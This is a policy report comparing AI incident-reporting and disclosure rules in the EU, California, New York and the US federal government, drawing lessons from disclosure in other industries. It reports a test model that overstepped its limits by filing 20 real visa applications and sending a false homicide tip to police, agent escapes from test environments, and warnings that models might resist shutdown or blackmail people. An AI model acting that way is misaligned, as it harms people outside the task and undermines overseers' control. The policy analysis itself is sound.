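The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The company has two days if a model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

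The EU's list of reportable incidents includes events that California's leaves out. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the EU authorities after the breach of Hugging Face, while California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything from these summaries that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as one they have already shown to be safe. The company makes the first judgement on how much publication is necessary, and a company that would rather not publish has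 an incentive to decide that little is.

EU law also requires officials to protect the confidential information and trade secrets they receive. The only document the AI Act itself makes every provider of a general-purpose model publish is a summary of its training data, which is more useful to copyright holders than to people trying to judge risk.

California and the EU differ most on released models. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment with every new model, but the state has no routine right to the full version. In the EU, the AI Office always receives the full report, but the public only sometimes gets a summary. Europeans therefore have to trust the AI Office to read the reports.

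### The White House process

No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, promising to find and fix safety problems, but it has no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator.

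The administration became more active in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. The model had been told to fill in a practice form, and it looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. On October 9, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the story. The task force described disclosure as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the report gave no way of checking compliance and no penalties.

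The White House's AI task force does not have a regulator's powers, so it can demand incident reports from companies but probably can't compel them to file. It adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At the same meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the next day on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

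The voluntary federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. California's compulsory definition of an incident involving loss of control requires a death or an injury, so the visa applications would probably count under the federal definition but not under California's. The federal definition leaves out cases in which an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving.

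The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, events that almost became control incidents. They set up channels for companies to share both kinds of report with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A regulator would need near misses for an indicator because serious incidents are so far too rare to show a trend. But a voluntary count can rise because companies have become more willing to report, and nobody could separate that from a real increase in near misses.

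Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on October 17 that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12 (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). The administration had not announced any mandatory requirement by then (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*).

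Accounts of the November meeting differ on who would get legal protection for reporting incidents. CNA, citing a spokesperson, reports that the task force discussed protection for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg interview with an unnamed official, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report. If the Shorouk News account is right, the government moved in about a month from threatening unspecified consequences to offering incentives.

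At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after an AI breakout, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). On December 3, the White House and the accord's signatories agreed on dates, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of the listed dates is for incident reporting. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February.

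The US government has another reason to want the information. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo's article points out that neither government can pass on much until its own companies tell it what has happened.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the Australian plan

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft federal law that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The law would cover only the biggest developers, defined by the size of the models they train and by having either yearly AI income above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These companies would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and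 would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the most serious kinds.

Much like California's law, the draft would make plans public and send incident reports to the government, and it borrows some of California's language. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, that could end California's quarterly internal-use summaries without an equivalent replacement. As of early November, it was a private draft and one of several competing proposals, so its terms could change a lot.

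California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. If OES designated one and most developers switched to it, the state's yearly report on incidents could become nearly empty, even if incidents had increased.

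Australia has also announced a law, but it has not yet created filing duties that developers must meet.

### The missing numbers

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could not tell from the public documents these laws require which company's safeguards fail more often, because the laws don't make companies measure the same thing. California's Act includes a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

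Suppose one developer reports that its safeguard blocked 99% of a set of dangerous requests that its own staff wrote. Another reports that ten outside experts spent a week trying to get past its safeguard, and two succeeded. Both summaries could comply with SB 53, but readers couldn't tell from them which safeguard is better. If either company changed its test the next year, readers also couldn't tell whether that company had improved. The committee's analysis describes a similar problem with the system cards that companies already published, which vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others when they aren't.

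California's transparency reports also appear too irregularly to serve as an indicator. Companies publish them when they release a model, so the number of results each year depends on how many models a company releases. The internal-use summary is the closest these laws come to a quarterly series, but it is confidential, and the company chooses its format and can change the interval.

Counting critical safety incidents will not fill the gap. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so the yearly total may well be zero for some time. That would be good news, but the total could be zero whether near misses had halved or risen tenfold. Anthropic's rate of blocked agent decisions, one in 47,000, changes long before anyone gets hurt, but none of these laws requires a company to calculate such a rate.

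Legislators had some reason to leave numbers out, because a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year, and statutes are slow to amend. The same reason favors letting a regulator choose and revise the figures, as the NRC did when it replaced its indicators for back-up safety systems. OES has little explicit power to do this. The Act lets it write rules on accepting federal standards but does not mention rules on indicators. OES could perhaps add a question to its incident report form, since the four listed items are a minimum, but it would still learn only about events that had already met the threshold.

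The table sets out the main filings in California, New York and the EU, with the voluntary federal channel for comparison.

| Rules | Document | Who files it, and when | Who can read it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework | Large developers, with a review every year | Anyone, apart from redactions | The document |
| California, SB 53 | Transparency report | All frontier developers, at each model release; only large ones cover risk | Anyone, apart from redactions | The document |
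| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | OES staff who need to know | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers, within 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life | OES and the officials it forwards the report to | No report; anonymised yearly totals go to the Legislature and governor from 2027 |
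| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone, apart from redactions | The document |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident report | Large developers, within 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly report |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework | Signatories, within five business days of confirming it | AI Office | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
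| EU Code of Practice | Model report | Signatories, by the time of release, with updates at least every six months for most top models | AI Office | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident report | Signatories, within two to 15 days depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |
| US federal guidance | Control incident and near-miss reports | Any developer that chooses to | The three federal agencies | Nothing by right |

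## What publication can be expected to achieve

No law yet requires every frontier developer to publish the same risk indicator on the same dates, so nobody has seen how companies would respond to such a law. Indirect evidence comes from economists' studies of what happened in other industries after officials made figures public, and from outside groups that have scored AI developers and published the results since 2023.

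California's lawmakers were fairly confident that publication works. SB 53 takes its phrase about accountability, competition and public trust from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice. The report applied the phrase to an approach it called "trust but verify", in which outsiders check what companies publish. The legislature kept the phrase but dropped the independent audits from the bill.

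### How a figure could change what a developer does

Publishing a figure changes nothing until somebody reads it and does something that the developer cares about. Five groups could do that.

| Who reads the figure | What they could do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from the safer developer | A figure they understand, measured the same way everywhere, and another supplier worth switching to |
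| Investors | Sell, or demand a higher return | News they didn't already have, and a reason to think the risk will cost the company money |
| Rival developers | Try to catch up with the best | Comparable figures, and managers who mind being behind |
| Journalists and experts | Find errors and explain them to everyone else | Enough of the method to check the figure |
| Legislators, regulators and courts | Make rules, investigate, award damages | Legal power, and a figure solid enough to rely on |

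Suppose every developer tested its safeguards with the same 1,000 dangerous requests and published how many got through, and the count was 10 at one company and 40 at another. A hospital could buy from the first company. Investors in the second might start to worry about lawsuits, and its engineers would know that 1% is achievable. A researcher who could see the requests might notice that most of the 40 were in languages other than English. A legislator could propose a ceiling of 20. If each company had written its own 1,000 requests, the counts would not be comparable, and only the researcher would learn much.

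A developer may also fix a problem early because it knows the figure will be published. Publication may therefore work without any customers switching, which makes its effect hard to measure.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving diners a very simple indicator by turning health inspectors' scores into letters, which restaurants put in their windows. An A meant 90 points or more out of 100, a B meant 80 to 89, and a C meant 70 to 79.

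Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue increased by almost 6% at restaurants with an A, barely changed at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie could not explain the whole drop by customers moving to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that restaurants had cleaned up their kitchens.

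For years, restaurant hygiene grading was the standard example of publication making people safer. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so illness was unusually high in the "before" period and would have fallen anyway. They found the same "effect" when they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

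The reanalysis is convincing on illness but doesn't affect the finding about revenue, so the Los Angeles case is still decent evidence that customers respond to a simple grade when choosing a restaurant. The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret, because inspectors may be more generous when one point decides the letter grade.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery around 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It published them first by hospital, and then by surgeon after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for the figures and won. Pennsylvania followed a little later. Hannan and colleagues (1994), who included the state's health commissioner, reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

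A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. If she operates on 90 routine patients, each with a 1% chance of dying, and ten very ill ones, each with a 20% chance, she should expect 2.9 deaths per 100 operations. If she turns away the ten, her expected rate drops to 1%, though her skill hasn't changed. Adjusting for illness is supposed to remove this temptation, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the state's formula leaves out.

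Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this using Medicare records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They included all heart attack patients, even those who didn't have surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on wouldn't skew the comparison. After the two states introduced report cards, surgeons shifted their operations towards healthier patients. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was an improvement, but overall spending rose and patients' results got worse, especially for the sickest. The study concluded that the report cards had done net harm, at least in the short run.

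Kolstad (2013) found a more encouraging effect in Pennsylvania that had little to do with patients' choices. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* estimates that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the money at stake. This is the best evidence that seeing rivals' figures can change conduct when customers don't react much.

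### Pollution figures and share prices

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their yearly releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the reports by company as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law that created it set no limits on releases. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied June 19, 1989, the day the first figures came out. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. The 436 listed companies in his sample lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value that day, which was small for companies of that size but statistically significant.

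In a follow-up study, *Information as Regulation* (1997), Konar and Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most on the news later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This comes closer than Hamilton's study to showing that publication changes conduct, although the companies reported those cuts themselves.

Investors probably sold because they had learned which companies were likely to face clean-up costs, lawsuits and tighter rules, not because they disliked pollution. The market reaction therefore depended on regulators and courts being able to make pollution expensive. A similar figure about AI would move share prices less if investors thought nobody would ever make the developer pay.

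### Public stress tests and secret bank ratings

Bank regulators publish some results and keep others confidential. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. In May 2009, the US authorities published the results for each of the 19 largest banks and said that ten of them needed to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but not by how much. Shares fell most at banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls. Publication also calmed the market, helped by a government promise to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately.

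European regulators did worse in 2010, when they stress-tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, and the country needed an international rescue that November. When a published result turns out to be wrong, people are less likely to believe the next one.

American examiners also rate every bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as capital, management and earnings, and banks may not reveal their ratings. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 2001) found that these examinations produced information that bond prices took several months to reflect. So confidential supervision can discover things that investors have missed. This finding can't show whether the secret ratings make banks safer than the published tests do, because the biggest banks have both.

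Goldstein and Sapra (2014) asked when publishing hurts, in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* They thought the tests did discipline banks, but they identified four possible costs:

- Banks may stop insuring one another. If ten banks know that one of them will lose $100 million but don't know which, each can agree to put in $10 million and all survive. If a regulator names the unlucky bank first, the other nine have no reason to join.
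- Managers may choose investments that do well in the test over ones that are better in the long run.
- Depositors and lenders may overreact, because each of them expects the others to run.
- Traders may stop doing their own research, so regulators learn less from market prices.

The second cost applies most readily to AI, since a developer could train its model to do well on any test whose results it has to publish. Bank runs are a weaker parallel, because a bank can fail when its depositors leave, but an AI company's models don't become more dangerous when its customers leave.

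### What made the difference

People reacted to published figures that were easy to understand and contained new information. Diners could understand a restaurant hygiene grade of B, and investors had never seen the pollution totals before they were published in 1989. Publication also had more effect when someone was ready to act on the figures, as the US Treasury was during the 2009 bank stress tests.

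The surgeons' figures were distorted because surgeons could turn away the sickest patients. In the same way, a frontier developer that writes its own safeguard test can leave out the hardest attacks. This kind of selection is harder when an indicator covers everything. Anthropic's rate of blocked agent decisions, for example, covers every action, so the company can't leave any out.

The evidence that publication lowers emissions and improves scores is stronger than the evidence that it makes anyone safer. The restaurant study reported a health benefit, but the benefit disappeared in the reanalysis. New York's bypass patients did die less often, but partly because of which patients had the surgery.

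### Customers of AI companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he's right, business customers should punish a developer whose agents keep escaping their limits.

Users react to problems they can see. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the AI blogger thezvi partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 on several models that users disliked. Users could judge those models by working with them. They can't judge a safeguard's failure rate that way, but a published figure would give them that information.

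Customers would find it hard to act on a published risk figure. Restaurants in Los Angeles had thousands of competitors, but there are only five to eight large frontier developers, and a hospital whose software relies on one model can't switch quickly. The most powerful customers also need publication least, because they can ask for the figures in their contracts and promise to keep them secret. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue. Publication helps the hospital more, but the hospital has little influence on its own.

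Models also change quickly. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches is part of staying at the frontier. A yearly figure for one model's safeguards could be out of date by the time a buyer reads it. Figures on the company's own practices, such as how long it takes to notice that an agent has escaped, should stay useful longer because they aren't tied to a single model.

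Customers also have little reason to care about harms that fall on other people. If an AI system leaks patients' records, the hospital suffers and will look for another supplier. If the same system helps a stranger plan an attack, or sabotages an experiment inside the company that built it, the hospital may never know. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) gives the example of someone in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm. That person never chose the product and had no purchase to cancel.

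### Investors and Anthropic's stock-market filing

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, describing their finances and main risks. Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026, and risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, had devoted about 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing.

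Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay running. It warned that AI systems now help with its research, so progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models and protect against them. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. It said that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organizations. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

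A long filing isn't necessarily a candid one, though. thezvi thought the filing played down the danger, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated making models behave as intended as mostly an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti complained that Anthropic described the risks of AI to its shareholders but left out the risks to everyone else. Both complaints are fair, but the second is mostly about the purpose of a prospectus, since securities law exists to protect people who buy shares.

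The warnings are also not quantified, unlike the finances. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Investors can compare that growth with next quarter's, but the warning that safeguards may fail will be just as true next quarter whether they have failed twice or two thousand times. Axadle reports that a version from before the public filing didn't say how much the company spends on safety research.

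Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share and charged $83. The price closed just over $97 on the first day, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This strong demand doesn't show that investors ignore published risks, because most of the warnings were old news and the price may already have allowed for them. The investors in Hamilton's study had learned something new, and a regular risk indicator would be closer to what he studied than a long list of possible risks.

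Even a worried investor would have little say at Anthropic. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders or the trust. Amodei promised on the day of the company's stock market debut that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The arrangement protects Anthropic equally well from shareholders who want less spending on safety and those who want more.

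Some risk indicators could even lead investors to favor more risk. People worried about losing control of AI are alarmed that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research. But thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. A shareholder who believes this will be pleased with 26% and hope for 50%. The figure can still be worth publishing, but the stock market can't be relied on to keep it down.

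Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents listed companies must announce promptly and require a yearly account of how they manage AI risk, copying a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. They wrote when Anthropic was still private, and they complained that listed companies disclosed "only platitudes". Their plan would produce more specific news than a list of risk factors, but the duty to disclose would depend on whether an investor would care. Officials learned something important about Anthropic's controls from the 20 visa applications that one of its models sent to the State Department, but the applications probably made no difference to the company's profits.

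### Scores for transparency and safety

Since 2023, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how much computing power they used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The rise in scores in 2024 was partly real. The researchers had changed their method and asked each company to send a report. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, because they were asked directly by people who were about to publish a score. All eight developers that had taken part the year before improved, although OpenAI gained only one point.

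The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the questions. They "raise the bar for several indicators" in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and they added low-scoring companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some of the decline was genuine. Meta's score halved, and AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

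The five Frontier Model Forum members that were scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, a published comparison would raise the lowest score and leave the others unchanged. Their suggestion would also explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses, led by IBM with a score of 95, were more open than the rest. Their customers may ask more questions, or the companies may be more used to paperwork. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mostly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives.

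That index measures openness, so a company can score well on it while publishing terrible safety results. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tries to grade safety itself. In 2024, Anthropic got the best grade of six companies, a C, and Meta failed, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In July 2026, Anthropic led nine companies with 2.66 on a four-point scale, a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta had climbed to fourth.

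Those grades don't show much improvement, and the seven reviewers choose their own weights, so a change of emphasis could account for half a grade. Some companies' conduct got worse while they were being graded. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

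Five developers published new or fuller safety frameworks, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and these are a more likely reason than a poor grade. The index may have had more influence on what companies were willing to tell its reviewers. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, notes that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time that winter. The 2026 grades fit this pattern. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while most companies got a D or worse on the Future of Life Institute's measure of how prepared they are for existential risks.

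The scores have led companies to disclose more, at least for a while, but there is little sign that they have made companies more careful. Neither index is a good test of a regular risk indicator, because both are outsiders' judgements of mostly public documents and neither is backed by a regulator.

### Experts, officials and courts

AI companies often publish their models' test scores, but Wan and colleagues found that they rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer it was trained on. For outside experts to check a published indicator, its method would need to be published too, as the NRC publishes its formulas.

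Officials have responded faster than customers or investors. Within days of Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, the White House demanded immediate reporting. Anthropic had told the government about the visa applications, so officials would have known without publication, but the news coverage made it awkward for them to do nothing.

The same disclosures included a false homicide tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that the model sent it in July, Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, which they could do only because they had the dates. A quarterly figure for how long a developer takes to notice such incidents would let officials see whether two months was unusual.

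Courts can act for people who aren't customers, which makes them especially important for AI. According to Moran, advocacy organizations are already suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs can often force a company to hand over internal records during a lawsuit, even if nothing has been published. But with a published count of escapes from test environments, their lawyers would know which records to ask for, and the company would have difficulty claiming later that it hadn't known.

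Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Fear of being sued gives a developer a reason to bring a bad figure down, but also a reason not to measure it.

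## Testing the reasons for keeping an indicator confidential

Companies and regulators that want to keep a figure from the public usually claim that it is a trade secret, or that publishing it would help an attacker, spread dangerous knowledge, stop people from reporting honestly, or make rival developers hurry. Each reason is sound for some figures but becomes a problem when lawmakers apply it to a whole document, as California's did with the internal-use summaries.

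Each of the five reasons depends on a prediction that somebody will behave worse once the figure is published. To test a reason, it helps to name that person and ask what they would do differently if they learned only the figure.

### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, commercially valuable information counts as a trade secret only if its owner guards it and others can't easily find it out by proper means. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the EU's definition is similar. They think it fits specific, bounded know-how better than huge amounts of data gathered from public sources.

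The claimed harm of publishing an indicator is that a rival gets for free what the company paid to discover. The test is whether a rival with only the figure could copy something, skip an experiment or make a better business decision.

A summary of a method usually helps a rival less than the method itself. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company that has invented a rule for filtering its training data. The company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Most risk indicators are summaries, and most measure results rather than methods, so publishing them would usually do little to help a rival copy a company's methods.

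Some figures would help rivals develop their own models. If a developer's filings showed that it had raised one training method's share of its research computing from 10% to 40% within a quarter, rivals would learn that the method works without paying for the failed experiments. That figure should stay confidential. Rivals can't build anything with the rate at which a monitor blocks agents' actions, so this rate doesn't need the same protection. Anthropic has already published its own rate.

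Companies can still make arguable trade secret claims over many kinds of information. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. Often nobody knows whether such a claim is valid until a court decides.

### xAI's challenge to California

The leading AI case on these claims is about training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they trained on. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and the number of data points, which developers may give as a general range. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

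xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. Its list of trade secrets, quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026), covers where its data comes from, how the datasets are made up, and how much data it uses. The last of these is a single number, so the company was claiming that even a total can be secret.

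Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own datasets "generalized" and "abstract". By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries of their data. OpenAI's describes its data in broad groups, such as public material and data from partners, and gives a rough date for when collection began, so a rival would struggle to copy anything from it.

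The ruling on speech, quoted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), was closer. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but hadn't shown that it was likely to. He noted that consumers' curiosity is generally not enough to justify compelled disclosure.

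xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of the company, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them did ask California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so developers still have to publish the summaries. This appeal only decides whether to suspend the law for now.

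A loss for California on the trade-secret claim would probably do limited damage to other AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry more about the speech claim, because a broad ruling could undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Hattingh thinks laws about catastrophic risk are safer, because the public has a stronger interest in mass-casualty risks than in training data and because these laws already exempt trade secrets.

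Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate disclosure laws, and its decision gives some idea of which AI figures a state could make companies publish. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which it saw as factual information that matters to investors. It blocked the requirements to estimate emissions across a supply chain and to publish a report on climate-related financial risk, as Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains.

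A count of blocked agent actions looks more like a company's report of its own emissions, while a written assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk report. If the comparison holds, a state could require the count with less legal risk than the risk summaries that SB 53 already makes developers publish. It may not hold, because both rulings are preliminary and the danger from AI may justify more required disclosure than the danger to investors does.

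The rule that a law must go no further than necessary also lets developers argue that filing the figure confidentially with a regulator would protect the public just as well. Hattingh, who mostly favours disclosure, concedes that regulators alone could meet some of the public's interest in training data. Lawmakers who want a figure published should therefore write down what customers, researchers or voters could do with it that a regulator couldn't.

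### Public-records requests and Article 78

The public can sometimes get a figure that a company filed privately by requesting it from the government. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and the much wider category of confidential "commercial or financial information." For decades, when the government had required a company to hand over information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm, which is close to the rival test.

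The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

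Suppose a developer gave a federal agency its count of near misses and the agency promised to keep it private. If the count qualified as commercial information, the agency could probably refuse a journalist's request without anyone explaining how a rival might use the number. A 2016 amendment allows agencies to withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, but courts are still working out how much this requirement adds.

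After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, the passengers' group Flyers Rights asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the technical details behind its decision to let the plane fly again, so that independent engineers could check it. The FAA refused, citing this exemption, and an appeals court sided with the agency in 2023.

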